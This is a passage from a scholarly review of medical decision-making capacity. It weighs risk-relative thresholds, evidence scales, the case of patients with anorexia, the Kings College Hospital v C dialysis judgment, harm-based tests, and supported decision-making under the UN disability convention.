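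Lawlor's own discussion suggests a simpler reason why the asymmetry seems natural, which is that doctors can easily mistake a decision that needs little checking for one that needs little ability. He imagines a man, offered cake or death, who chooses death because he doesn't know the English word and hopes it is less fattening. This man is not competent to choose either option. If he had said "cake", Lawlor would have given it to him anyway, because no harm would come of it. Similarly, it may be right to operate on Joe after a confused yes because the operation is good for him, not because he had the capacity to accept it.

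Lawlor also thinks that, in practice, the asymmetry can make it deceptive to ask for a patient's decision. Suppose assessors have established that Joe is competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it. If his surgeon then asks whether he wants it, she is offering him a choice he does not have, because only a yes will count. So although Lawlor defends the asymmetry in principle, he thinks it matters little once doctors know how competent the patient is.

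### More evidence instead of more ability

Wicclair and Joseph DeMarco preferred an evidence scale, in which every answer requires the same level of competence, but a riskier answer requires better evidence that the patient has it. A short conversation might be enough if Joe accepts the operation, but his refusal would require much stronger evidence.

The evidence scale depends on a distinction between true capacity and the test for capacity, which *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas, 2022) makes explicit. True capacity is the level of ability a person needs to decide autonomously, and nobody can choose that level. The test for capacity is the level a patient has to demonstrate before doctors treat her decision as autonomous. People have to set this level themselves, for instance by choosing a pass mark on the MacCAT-T, because they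 cannot measure a patient's abilities perfectly and do not know exactly how much ability autonomy requires.

Douglas accepts that true capacity may be the same whether a patient accepts or refuses treatment, but argues that the test should be harder for refusals. Doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients, so wrongly accepting an incapable patient's consent does little harm, while wrongly accepting her refusal leaves her without a treatment she needed. Pugh objects that Douglas has counted only one kind of mistake. The table shows both kinds for Joe.

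| | Joe accepts | Joe refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrongly find that he has capacity | He has an operation that is probably in his interests anyway | He may die of a curable cancer without having understood the choice |
| Doctors wrongly find that he lacks capacity | Someone else probably authorises the same operation | Surgeons operate on a capable man against his will |

Both serious mistakes are in the last column. A harder test for refusals makes the upper mistake, honouring an incompetent refusal, rarer, but it makes the lower one, overriding a competent refusal, more common. The error-cost formula does not always justify that trade-off.

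Pugh's own proposal, the quality-of-evidence view, is meant to make both mistakes rarer. The threshold and the pass mark stay the same, but doctors investigate more thoroughly when the stakes are high. In an example he adapts from the official guidance on the English Act, Elliot agreed to move into a care home, then broke his leg and told hospital staff that he did not want to go back. The nurses suspect that he is depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he is not depressed, which could save him from being wrongly overruled. His daughter might report that he is contradicting everything he has ever said about care homes, which would be a reason to talk to him again before accepting his answer.

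Doctors should not investigate every patient this way, because it takes staff time and may distress patients or make them doubt their own judgment. Pugh thinks the investigation is worth these drawbacks when Joe refuses treatment but probably not when he accepts it.

Wilks had already objected that checking a standard less carefully is the same as lowering it, just as a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for a grade. Pugh replies that an easy exam lets through students who still have not learned the material. He also imagines a virus that people can pass on only when their viral load reaches 100, and a test that detects any load above 50. Officials might quarantine everyone who tests positive, but a person with a load of 70 would still not be infectious. If the virus mutated so that people became infectious at 50, the quarantine would be much easier to justify, even though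 the test had not changed.

Pugh is right that the test and the thing it measures are different. But Wilks's point partly applies to the evidence scale, because "more evidence" can mean either that doctors must investigate more carefully, as Pugh proposes, or that they must be more certain of a patient's capacity before they respect her refusal. Requiring more certainty works much like raising the pass mark, since some capable patients will fail to convince their doctors. It also comes close to making patients prove their capacity, the mistake that JB's psychiatrists made.

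Pugh's view avoids that problem. But even the best assessment may leave doubt about whether a patient is competent, and a rule about how thoroughly to assess competence does not settle whose decision should then prevail.

### Complexity instead of severity

Mellgard and Gligorov think the threshold for competence should depend only on how complex a decision is, and they measure complexity by how difficult the decision is for the particular patient. People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease have trouble learning new facts but often keep old knowledge and settled values. A man who had diabetes for years before his dementia may still be able to decide about his insulin, but not about treatment for a newly discovered illness. He may also be able to choose a surrogate, because he already knows whom he trusts.

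Mellgard and Gligorov cite a study by Scott Kim and colleagues in which assessors judged that 54.8% of participants with Alzheimer's disease could appoint a surrogate, 37.7% could consent to a randomised trial, and 3.8% could consent to a trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. The more complicated decisions may have needed more ability, but the assessors may also have raised the threshold because the trials seemed riskier. Mellgard and Gligorov acknowledge that the results fit either explanation.

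None of these differences is between accepting and refusing the same treatment. Schöne-Seifert separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is the ordinary claim that capacity is specific to a decision. A patient with mild dementia may be able to decide about antibiotics for a urinary infection but not about complex brain surgery, and she could lack the capacity both to accept the surgery and to refuse it. The second, much stranger claim is that she can accept the antibiotics but not refuse them.

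The distinction also allows a sliding scale without the asymmetry. Doctors could set the threshold by the stakes of the whole decision and apply it to both consent and refusal. Berens and Kim found that some supporters of a rising threshold reject the asymmetry. One of them, Govert den Hartogh, accepts that doctors may have a reason to investigate capacity only when a patient refuses. But he thinks that if they find the patient lacks capacity, the finding applies to the patient's consent as well.

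### Joe near the threshold

The views differ most over patients of moderate ability. Suppose Joe has mild dementia, ability is scored from 0 to 100, and the ordinary threshold is 50. After a short interview, an assessor scores Joe at 55 and is 70% confident that he is above 50. The thresholds and other figures in the table are invented.

| View | Joe accepts | Joe refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold depends on the risk of the answer (40 to accept, 70 to refuse) | Has capacity | Lacks capacity |
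| Threshold depends on the stakes of the whole decision (70 for either) | Lacks capacity | Lacks capacity |
| Evidence scale (60% confidence to accept, 90% to refuse) | Doctors respect his answer | Doctors need more evidence |
| Douglas's test (pass mark of 45 to accept, 65 to refuse) | Passes | Fails, but may truly have capacity |
| Pugh's quality-of-evidence view (50 for either) | The short interview is enough | Doctors assess him thoroughly |
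| Complexity view (50 for either, as the choice is simple) | Has capacity | Has capacity |

Suppose Joe refuses and his doctors investigate further. They talk to his family, interview him again in the morning, when his mind is clearest, and ask a psychiatrist to see him. They still put him at 55 but are now 95% confident that he is above 50. His refusal stands on the evidence scale and on Pugh's view. It does not stand on the sliding scale, because he needs a score of 70, however strong the evidence that he scores 55. He also still fails Douglas's test.

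If the investigation puts Joe clearly below 50, he lacks capacity on Pugh's view, and he would have lacked it even if he had said yes. The surgeon could probably still have operated, but on someone else's authority or in Joe's best interests, not because Joe consented.

The hardest case is when the assessor is only 70% confident that Joe has capacity. Doctors may then overrule him under the evidence scale, even though he probably has capacity, while a presumption of capacity would leave him the final say. The presumption seems the better default here, because the doctors have already assessed him carefully and their best guess is that he can decide.

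### Definitions behind the disagreement

Supporters of a rising threshold wrote 22 of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, including six of the eight published before 1990. Every publication that backed only rising evidence appeared in 1990 or later. Eleven publications used the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment as an objection, and 15 tried to answer it. Some of the 15 accepted the asymmetry as an oddity worth tolerating, while others treated accepting and refusing as separate decisions or limited the asymmetry to deciding when to start an assessment.

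Authors' support for a rising threshold closely followed their definitions of capacity. Of the 17 publications that defined capacity partly by circumstances outside the person, such as risk, 16 supported a rising threshold. None of the nine that defined it purely by the person's abilities supported one. *Competency and Risk‐relativity* (Buller, 2001) rejects both definitions as explanations of how a person can be competent to make one decision but not another.

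These figures follow partly from the definitions, because anyone who thinks that the threshold rises with risk must also think that capacity depends partly on risk. It is harder to explain by definition alone why 12 of the 15 publications that relied mainly on a shared or objective idea of well-being backed a rising threshold, compared with two of the six that relied mainly on the patient's own idea of it. The numbers are small, but they fit Saks's worry about who defines harm.

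Berens and Kim acknowledge that the counts also depend on how they read each work. They put Lawlor and Manson among those who think only the required evidence of capacity should rise with risk, whereas Pugh lists both as defenders of risk-relative standards. Lawlor is hard to place because he defends a higher threshold for refusals in theory but relies on more careful testing in practice.

None of the critics in the review attacked the evidence scale, and many adopted it, apparently because it let them account for risk without the asymmetry. It has therefore drawn less criticism than the sliding scale, although using it can also mean overruling people who probably have capacity.

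### Risk under the Mental Capacity Act

English judges favoured sliding scales before Parliament passed the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The best-known example is Lord Donaldson's remark in Miss T's case that more serious decisions require greater capacity. In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin argue that the Act adopts neither a rising threshold nor a rising standard of evidence.

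In 1993 the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, first quoted with approval the idea that the threshold for capacity should rise with the stakes, then rejected it and concluded that a broad understanding should be enough for any decision. It still expected courts to demand stronger proof when the consequences were grave, because judges at the time often treated the civil standard of proof as flexible. The House of Lords ended that practice in 2008 in *Re B*, a case about taking a child into care. Lord Hoffmann held that the only civil standard is whether something is more likely than not. The Act applies the same standard to any question about capacity in legal proceedings, so courts cannot require stronger proof because a decision is riskier.

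Risk still matters indirectly, because the Act requires a person to be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Shipsides and his co-authors compare two men recovering from head injuries who want to make a risky investment. One would stake a tiny fraction of his savings and the other nearly everything he has. The second man has to understand what he would lose, what care he will need and how he would pay for it. He may therefore lack capacity when the first man has it, even if their abilities are identical and the court applies the same threshold to both.

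Under this rule, accepting and refusing require the same competence, because Joe has to understand the consequences of both whichever he chooses. English judges assess whether a patient can decide about the treatment, without separately assessing his capacity to accept it and to refuse it. But the rule requires more competence for a riskier decision only when that decision is also more complicated. Joe's choice is dangerous but simple, so the danger adds little to what he has to understand.

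Higher risk can still justify a more careful assessment. Shipsides and colleagues call this a risk-investment scale, because doctors invest more time and expertise when more is at stake, and it is close to what Pugh recommends. They find support for it in *Arskaya v Ukraine*, a European Court of Human Rights case. A man with symptoms of a mental disorder had repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took his refusals at face value. The court found a violation of the right to life, partly because the doctors should have established whether he was able to decide before relying on his refusals.

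Most decisions never reach a judge, and on the wards acceptance and refusal are again treated somewhat differently. The Act protects people who give care or treatment if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity, and reasonably believe that he lacks it and that they are acting in his best interests. Shipsides and colleagues argue that in an emergency, less is needed to make such a belief reasonable when treatment would save the patient's life, and more is needed to justify relying on a dangerous refusal. If Joe were bleeding heavily and there was no time for a proper assessment, a doctor who doubted his capacity could act on his acceptance much more readily than on his refusal. Joe's operation is not an emergency, so his doctors have time to find out whether he can decide.

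## Can someone pass the test and still be unable to decide?

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart gave the MacCAT-T to ten young women with anorexia nervosa and interviewed them about their illness, why they had lost so much weight, and what might lead them to refuse treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the women scored about as well as healthy people. Yet most of them meant to keep losing weight, and they ranked thinness above family, friends, education, work and life itself. "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to," one said, but losing weight was the main thing. Many people find it obvious that such a patient cannot decide about her own treatment. If they are right, someone can have the four abilities the test measures and still be unable to decide.

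Defenders of the four abilities can reply that many of these patients fail the appreciation requirement. *First, do no harm*, a 2022 critique of the idea of "terminal" anorexia, points out that patients are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment but do not see that the risks apply to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a literature review, adds that patients who clearly do not want to die may not believe that death is close. An assessor who asks the right questions can use the existing test to detect both problems.

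But some patients know exactly how ill they are. In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins (2023) notes that only two of Tan's ten patients clearly lacked appreciation. She loosely bases an imaginary patient on the others: Terence, who has had anorexia for two years. He knows that he is dangerously thin and will probably die unless doctors feed him, and he says he would rather die than put on weight. His assessors find that he has capacity, and he starves to death in his flat a few weeks later.

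It is hard to say how common patients like Terence are. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave almost the same split. So the usual methods already find diminished capacity in about a third of these women, and the dispute is about some of the rest.

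### Values that come from an illness

Tan and her colleagues proposed that some values are "pathological" because a mental disorder causes them. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood also has an unusual value, but hers comes from her religion. Under this proposal, an assessor could discount Terence's wish to be thin because his disorder caused it, without having to call the wish itself bad. Assessors already treat disbelief this way when they distinguish delusions from religious doctrine.

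Many doctors find this idea intuitive. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a 2008 survey, 72% of respondents agreed that a patient's refusal of treatment is driven by anorexia and does not fully reflect her true wishes. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, a later survey of 223 doctors in three countries, those who thought patients lacked capacity gave more weight to pathological values.

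One objection is that the explanation is circular. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself. Evidence of a separate cause would weaken this objection. For instance, if starvation had altered a patient's priorities, they might change back once she was better fed. But Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, points out that many patients made a considered choice to lose weight while they were still well, so their desire came before the illness.

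The proposal also brings back judging capacity by diagnosis. If all patients with anorexia have pathological values, and such values are enough to make someone incapable, then none of them can refuse treatment. In Elzakkers's sample, that would take the decision away from all 46 women whom clinicians judged capable.

Courts may already reason this way. The legal scholar Boyle, cited by Gough, suspects that judges infer incapacity from anorexia itself, and *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the same complaint about clinical assessments. Boyle found no recorded case in which a court held that a patient with anorexia had the capacity to refuse treatment. This is suspicious but not proof, since hospitals probably go to court mainly over their most severely ill patients.

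The most serious objection is that a value's cause does not show that the person cannot decide. Someone who has survived cancer may care less about her career and more about her children. Her illness caused the change, but nobody would say it left her unable to make decisions. Tan's proposal needs an explanation of how a pathological value damages decision-making, and nobody has yet given one that most philosophers accept.

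Hope and his colleagues later tried to fill the gap by comparing anorexia to an optical illusion. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a patient may feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, and when food arrives she acts on the feeling. If her doctor then asks why she refuses to eat, the only logical answer she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. She may never have held that preference before the conversation, but on the MacCAT-T it looks like a sound reason. This plausibly explains how someone could pass the test without being able to decide, but it gives an assessor no way to distinguish patients who have made up a preference from those who really hold it.

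### Emotion and the future

The philosopher Louis Charland argued that a creature with no emotions would care about nothing and so would have no basis for making decisions. If he is right, a list of abilities that leaves out emotion is incomplete, and a patient whose emotions are damaged could be unable to decide even if she understands the facts perfectly.

Severe depression is the usual example. A depressed patient may understand a risk and accept that it applies to her, but not care what happens to her. The philosopher Carl Elliott, whose work Hindmarch and colleagues review, thought that someone with so little concern for her own welfare could not be accountable for agreeing to risky research. Hindmarch and colleagues also describe John Smith, a severely depressed man who refused treatment for a treatable lung condition and died without anyone having tried to treat his depression.

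Strong emotion can also stop a person from revising her beliefs about the future. The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern described a patient, Ms G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern thinks that in this state a person becomes certain of a bleak future, and no evidence can change her mind while the emotion lasts. In Hawkins's adaptation of the case, the patient is Donna, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, many friends and a career she loves. She goes willingly into hospital to have her second leg amputated. After the operation her husband tells her he is moving out, and she refuses even antibiotics. A junior psychiatrist finds she has capacity, and she dies of an infection within days.

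Several writers whom Hindmarch and colleagues review would say that a patient like Donna fails appreciation. Hawkins doubts that assessors would agree, because Donna's despair mainly changes what she wants, which they are not supposed to question. The assessor might settle the matter by asking whether Donna would take the antibiotics if she knew that in a year she would be painting again and enjoying her friends' company. If she says yes, her refusal depends on a belief about the future, and the assessor can check whether evidence affects that belief. A new criterion would make a difference only if she says no because she no longer cares.

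Any such criterion would have to separate harmful emotional influences from helpful ones, and nobody has a neutral way to do it. Fear, for example, can stop a patient from agreeing to a reckless operation. Gough points out that optimism and pessimism affect everyone's estimate of the odds. People do not usually lose the right to decide because of them. Observers tend to think emotion has distorted a decision when they dislike the result, so a test of emotion could easily become a test of whether the patient agrees with the doctor.

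The mistakes would especially affect people whose emotions are unusual. Some theorists worry that autistic patients would fail because they respond differently from most people, even though they are able to decide. Dying patients would also be at risk of failing, since many have good reason to be sad.

Sometimes doctors can avoid the problem by waiting. Hindmarch and colleagues cite a sample of psychiatric inpatients in which the odds of regaining capacity within a month were about five times as high for patients with depression as for those with schizophrenia and related disorders. Only 16 of the patients had depression, so the estimate is rough. Donna's infection left no time to wait, but when a decision can be put off, treating the depression and asking again seems better than inventing a new test.

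### Whose values are they?

The psychiatrist Scott Kim suggested in 2016 that a patient should be able to decide by her own authentic values, which he called the "ability to value". An assessor would ask whether the choice is out of character. If it is, the assessor would ask whether the new values appeared when a mental disorder began or after an event connected with it. A clear example would be someone who stopped taking antidepressants three weeks ago and soon began wanting to die.

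This works badly for anorexia, because many patients fall ill so young that they never had settled adult values to compare with their present ones, and some regard the illness as part of who they are. The requirement also risks overruling people who have truly changed their minds, including those who have learned from being ill what they can bear. Kim knew this and did not think inauthentic values were enough to show incapacity. Hawkins objected that his caution leaves many of the troubling patients with capacity. Both points are fair. A stricter requirement would find more patients like Terence incapable, but it would also overrule more people who had simply changed.

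Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, moved the focus from the values themselves to what a patient can do with them. They divide the ability into four parts:

| Part | Example of a patient who has trouble with it |
|---|---|
| Having values | A severely depressed man who does not care whether he lives or what doctors do |
| Gaining access to them | A woman who wants treatment but is so afraid of needles that she can think of nothing else |
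| Reasoning with them | A man with schizophrenia who agrees to a pacemaker, then over two days keeps refusing and agreeing again |
| Acting on them | A man with an addiction who decides not to take drugs and then takes them |

One woman with anorexia described longing to eat a bowl of melon that her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she could not eat it. Harcarik and colleagues would say that she had made a decision but could not act on it. They can say this without criticising her values.

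As safeguards, they also require that the impairment be substantial and that some dysfunction of the mind or brain reasonably explain it. Most people with addictions would still have capacity, even though they often act against their better judgment.

This version more readily recognises capacity in people with unusual values. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a man who wants surgeons to amputate a healthy leg because it has always felt alien to him. He compares a life of distress with a life without the leg and chooses the second, so they conclude that his ability to value is intact. But if Terence has compared life at a healthy weight with death, and consistently prefers death, he seems to have capacity by the same reasoning. Their account explains patients who are torn or paralysed by indecision much better than patients who are sure.

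Philosophers often treat a desire as a person's own if it fits with her other desires and beliefs. Gough argues that when a patient with severe anorexia is sure of her decision, this fit may be a symptom. Her desire to lose weight becomes so powerful that she gives up whatever conflicts with it, eventually including the wish to live. Gough calls this "tyrannical coherence". He proposes that a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any single emotion or desire on the decision.

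That could explain why Terence's consistency does not reassure us. But an assessor would struggle to tell someone who cannot resist a desire from someone who does not want to resist it. A devout Jehovah's Witness may have organised her whole life around her faith and be just as unable to set it aside. Unless the test can distinguish her from Terence, assessors who use it would overrule the patients the process approach was meant to protect.

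### The woman who refused dialysis

In September 2015 an Englishwoman of about 50, known as C, took 60 paracetamol tablets with champagne on a beach. In the previous year she had been treated for breast cancer and had lost her home and business when a long relationship ended. The overdose damaged her liver and kidneys. Her liver was recovering, but she needed dialysis three times a week. In November one of her doctors estimated that her kidneys had an 85% to 95% chance of recovering, but he thought the chance would fall below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. C refused further dialysis, and without it she would probably die in five to ten days.

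The hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that she lacked capacity. The hospital accepted that she could understand and remember the facts and communicate a decision. Two psychiatrists thought she could not use or weigh them, because she rejected her good prognosis and could not imagine a future in which she recovered. A third thought she had capacity, but he did not explain why in his report.

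MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, found that the hospital had not proved its case. The judge saw from C's medical records that the news had been less consistently good than the two psychiatrists supposed. The day before one refusal, a doctor had told her that nobody could be sure how far she would recover. She had told the third psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but did not want to. When a representative of the Official Solicitor, who acted for her in court, asked whether she would still refuse if she knew she was going to recover, she said yes.

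C refused dialysis because it was painful and exhausting, and because she dreaded needing it for life. She also did not want to be old, poor or plain, or to live without what she called her "sparkle". Her daughters told the court that this was entirely in keeping with the way she had always lived.

MacDonald held that a patient who considers a fact and decides to give it no weight has still weighed it. He thought one psychiatrist had set the standard too high by expecting a "balanced, nuanced" position. Even if C had been unable to weigh her prognosis, he would have hesitated to attribute that to a personality disorder, because she might have just been stubborn. He called the case finely balanced, and two experienced psychiatrists disagreed with him. C had died by April 2016, according to the index entry for *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*.

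The judgment leaves a problem, because a patient who *cannot* give any weight to her future may sound exactly like one who chooses not to. C's behaviour helps to tell the two apart. She refused dialysis in late September but changed her mind the same day, after her father and a friend talked to her. In November a doctor told her she could be out with a drink in her hand by Christmas, and she agreed to try dialysis again, then decided against it. Other people's arguments could change her mind, an ability Halpern thinks patients like Ms G lack.

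### Should the harm itself count?

In *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022) reject MacDonald's view that a decision's consequences for the patient's welfare are irrelevant to capacity. They argue that assessors should sometimes find a person incapable because the person's choice is seriously harmful. Culver and Gert had drawn a similar conclusion about the depressed woman who was too frightened to accept electroconvulsive therapy, although it had helped her before.

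That woman's case may not need an outcome test. Under Harcarik and colleagues' account, an assessor could ask whether terror had kept her from considering her wish to be well. If it had, she might lack capacity because of how she reached the decision. If she had considered that wish and still found the treatment unbearable, the harm from her decision would be the only remaining reason to find that she lacked capacity.

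Relying on harm raises the problem of who defines it. In *The Nature of Harm*, Schantz and Fox reply to Pickering and his co-authors that philosophers have argued for fifty years about what harm is without settling it. C's doctors thought losing decades of life would be a terrible harm, while C thought living through them would be. Hawkins objects that an appeal to harm has no built-in limit. Ordinary adults make disastrous choices and keep their authority, so we need to explain why this patient should lose hers.

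She tries to supply the limit by defining capacity as the ability to look after one's own interests at least as well as most people can. A patient who has the four abilities would lack capacity only if there is both good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own welfare and a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Assessors would consider whether the patient would probably be happy, whether she could pursue what matters to her, and how much she would suffer, all from her own point of view over time. Her choice would stand unless several trained people agreed that she lacked capacity.

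Hawkins thinks Terence would fail this test because he still has a good chance of full recovery. Someone who had been ill for decades and had little prospect of a better life might pass it. The table compares how the proposals would probably treat the three patients.

| Proposal | Terence | Donna | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities only | Has capacity | Has capacity | Has capacity |
| Pathological values | Lacks capacity | Unclear, as she may have no disorder | Unclear, as her disorder was hard to separate from her character |
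| Kim's authentic values | Depends on what he valued before | Out of character, but perhaps not because of illness | Has capacity |
| Ability to value | Has capacity unless he is torn or unable to act | Lacks capacity if grief blocks her values | Has capacity |
| Hawkins's two conditions | Lacks capacity | Lacks capacity | Probably has capacity, as assessors would be likely to disagree |
| Harmfulness counts | Probably lacks capacity | Probably lacks capacity | May lack capacity |

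Hawkins's proposal gives the answers that most people seem to want, but those answers depend largely on her second condition. Suppose a healthy man refuses the same life-saving treatment as Terence for an equally poor reason. He keeps his authority because he belongs to no group known for such mistakes. Hawkins replies, correctly, that a diagnosis alone is never enough to overrule someone. Still, some patients with anorexia would have made the same choice without the illness, and they would be overruled partly because other patients with anorexia have made such mistakes.

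### Counting the people overruled

Paul Appelbaum, who helped devise the four-ability test, thinks that anyone who wants to add a fifth ability should show how many incapable people it would detect, how many capable people it would wrongly fail, and whether different assessors would agree. Harcarik and colleagues accept that they have no such data.

Invented figures show why the rate of wrongly failing capable patients matters. Suppose 1,000 patients refuse treatment after passing the usual test, and 50 of them are unable to decide. If a new criterion detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly fails 10% of the others, it would identify 40 patients who are unable to decide, but 95 capable patients would also be overruled. Now suppose assessors use it only for 100 patients with a relevant condition, such as anorexia, who include 40 of the 50. It would identify 32 patients who are unable to decide,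 and six capable patients would be overruled. Restricting the criterion to such patients, as Hawkins does, therefore means that far fewer capable patients are overruled, but all of them have a relevant condition.

The real error rates could be much higher, because assessors would be judging motives and emotions under pressure. Tsigkaropoulou, Gonidakis and Michopoulos argue in *Beyond Principles* (2026) that clinicians' own fears and beliefs affect their ethical judgments about patients with anorexia, and that supervision should bring these into the open. A doctor who is afraid that a patient will starve may sincerely mistake a firm desire for a tyrannical one.

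Scottish law lets doctors treat some of these patients without claiming that they cannot decide. Tsigkaropoulou and colleagues explain that it permits intervention when a patient's decision-making ability is "significantly impaired", even if the patient retains some capacity. MacDonald stressed that in England the patient must be *unable* to decide. The Scottish standard lets doctors be more candid about someone like Terence, but it also lets them overrule people who would keep the final say in England.

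## Should people who fail the test keep some authority?

Tan, Hawkins and others want to overrule some patients who pass the usual test. Other critics object that the test takes decisions away from people who can make them, or whose wishes should count even if they can't.

### Refusing without comparing the options

Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia and kidney disease, stopped eating and taking her medicines in her nursing home and said repeatedly that she "just wants to die". With regular dialysis and a feeding tube she would probably have lived to leave hospital, but she refused both. "I don't want any more procedures or tubes in me," she said, and she asked to go home. Her doctors found that she lacked capacity because she did not understand her options and could not say why she had a catheter in her chest. Her daughter consented instead. Staff had to sedate and restrain Mrs P to treat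 her, and she pulled out the feeding tube.

Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, argue that Mrs P may have been entitled to refuse. The usual test requires a patient to compare all her options, including no treatment. They think a patient can have the capacity to refuse without meeting that requirement, in either of two ways.

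In a burdens-based refusal, the patient objects so strongly to some feature of every available treatment that no benefit could make up for it. If Mrs P will not accept tubes in her body under any circumstances, she does not need to know how one feeding tube differs from another. In a goals-based refusal, treatment would defeat the aim that matters most to the patient. If Mrs P's overriding aim is to let her illness take its course, she needs to know only that the doctors are trying to prolong her life.

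Outside hospitals, people often refuse a whole category of options without considering each one. Someone who cannot bear to move house can turn down every flat in the city without viewing any, and someone committed to celibacy does not have to consider each possible partner.

Navin and colleagues also require that the patient give the same reason consistently and without coercion, and that her refusal not result from a delusion or mental illness. She must understand in a general way how serious the consequences could be. A child who rejects all vaccines because she hates needles would probably fail this condition, because she does not know what she is risking. Doctors also need evidence that the burden or goal is overriding, which can come from what the patient says now, what she said before her memory failed, or how she has lived.

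Mrs P's doctors could have looked for that evidence by asking whether she would accept a tube for one week if she could then go home for good. If she said yes, tubes would not be an overriding burden, and somebody would have to compare a week of treatment with the life it made possible. If she said no, knowing that she would die, more facts about feeding tubes would add very little. But a frightened patient may refuse everything in the same words every day without having an overriding reason. Consistency alone is therefore weaker evidence than the proposal requires, and Mrs P's earlier life matters more.

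Some people think an overriding goal is irrational because every goal should be open to trade-offs. Navin and colleagues reply that this view would count anyone who keeps kosher as irrational. Another criticism is that the proposal changes too little, since it keeps the four abilities and the all-or-nothing verdict and alters only how much understanding, appreciation and reasoning a refusal requires. An English judge who asked Mrs P for only a "broad, general understanding" might reach the same result without a new kind of capacity. But the proposal conflicts with the sliding scale, because it lets a patient of modest ability make the most dangerous choice available to her.

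### A score instead of a gate

In *Ditching decision-making capacity*, Fogal and Schwan (2023) criticize the proposal as too conservative and argue for giving up the idea of capacity altogether. They imagine two patients with identical abilities, Hansel and Gretel, who each have an infected toe and moderate paranoia and mania. Both refuse amputation, partly because they distrust the doctors and partly because they dislike the idea of losing a toe. Doctors can treat Gretel's infection if it spreads, but Hansel also has diabetes and a lung disease, so another serious infection would almost certainly kill him. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should accept Gretel's refusal and reject Hansel's.

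A sliding scale gives this result because, under it, Gretel has capacity and Hansel lacks it. But the danger changes only what Hansel stands to lose, and his choice is still as much his own as Gretel's is hers. When doctors say that he lacks capacity, they hide that they are overruling a partly autonomous choice for his own good. The finding also can't justify overruling him, because they have already taken his welfare into account in making it. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but it would treat Hansel and Gretel alike, and Fogal and Schwan think that would be wrong for one of them.

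Fogal and Schwan would replace capacity with a score that measures only how autonomous a decision is. Doctors would weigh the score against the patient's welfare and values, the harm of imposing treatment, and fairness. If the decision scored above a certain threshold, which most adults could reach, the patient would have the final say, whatever the stakes. Below that threshold, doctors would still give her autonomy some weight. Nobody has built this measure yet, though they hope to.

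Patients could lose a protection under the new scheme. At present, a doctor who wants to overrule a patient has to show that she cannot decide. Under the scheme, he could admit that she has some capacity and argue that her welfare matters more. Fogal and Schwan answer that doctors already do this but present it as a capacity assessment, and that they could write down their real reasons instead. Written reasons would be easier to challenge. But a patient just below the new cut-off would have to win an argument about her own welfare, usually against a doctor who had already decided what was good for her.

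In arguing against a fixed threshold, they also assume that a patient who falls below it gets no say. Under English law, such a patient's wishes still count. A judge found that Mr B lacked capacity but refused to let surgeons amputate his foot. A judge could also find that both Hansel and Gretel lack capacity but refuse to let surgeons amputate Gretel's toe, because removing it against her will would do more harm than another treatable infection. Gretel would get the outcome she wanted, but the judge would make the final decision.

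### Support instead of a test

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities offers a more radical alternative. It guarantees disabled people, on an equal basis with others, legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, and rejected any test that takes away legal capacity because that skill is weak. According to *Contentment is not consent* (Wells, 2026), the committee wants states to stop letting some people decide for others and to provide support instead, such as accessible information, time, trusted means of communication and help with deciding.

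Suppose a man with a learning disability needs a hernia operation. He might visit the ward, look at pictures of the procedure, have his sister or an AI system reword the leaflet, and give his answer in Makaton, a system of signs and symbols. He still makes the decision himself. English law already requires this kind of help before anyone finds that a person lacks capacity. That duty troubled critics of the assisted dying bill. If the help fails, the law lets someone else decide.

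Critics object that some people cannot reach a decision however much help they get. Some can understand the possible arrangements for their care but cannot weigh them up, and others cannot understand what care they need. A person who has very severe dementia or has had a major stroke may be unable to express any view. The committee says that others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. The legal scholar Donnelly, whom Wells quotes, thinks this approach fails to acknowledge "that there are things that we do not, and cannot, know".

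Donnelly's objection is a good reason to keep surrogates. A helper who guesses what a silent patient wants and reports the guess as the patient's decision has a surrogate's power without admitting it. But the objection applies to relatively few people, and it doesn't justify skipping the pictures and the ward visit for the man with the hernia.

Ireland has moved towards helping people make their own decisions while keeping a capacity test. Its *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, in force since 2023, is replacing wardship, a system in which the courts treated a person as lacking capacity in every area of life. Under the Act, a person can appoint an assistant to help with decisions, or a co-decision-maker to make them jointly. A court can appoint a representative to decide for someone when such help is not enough.

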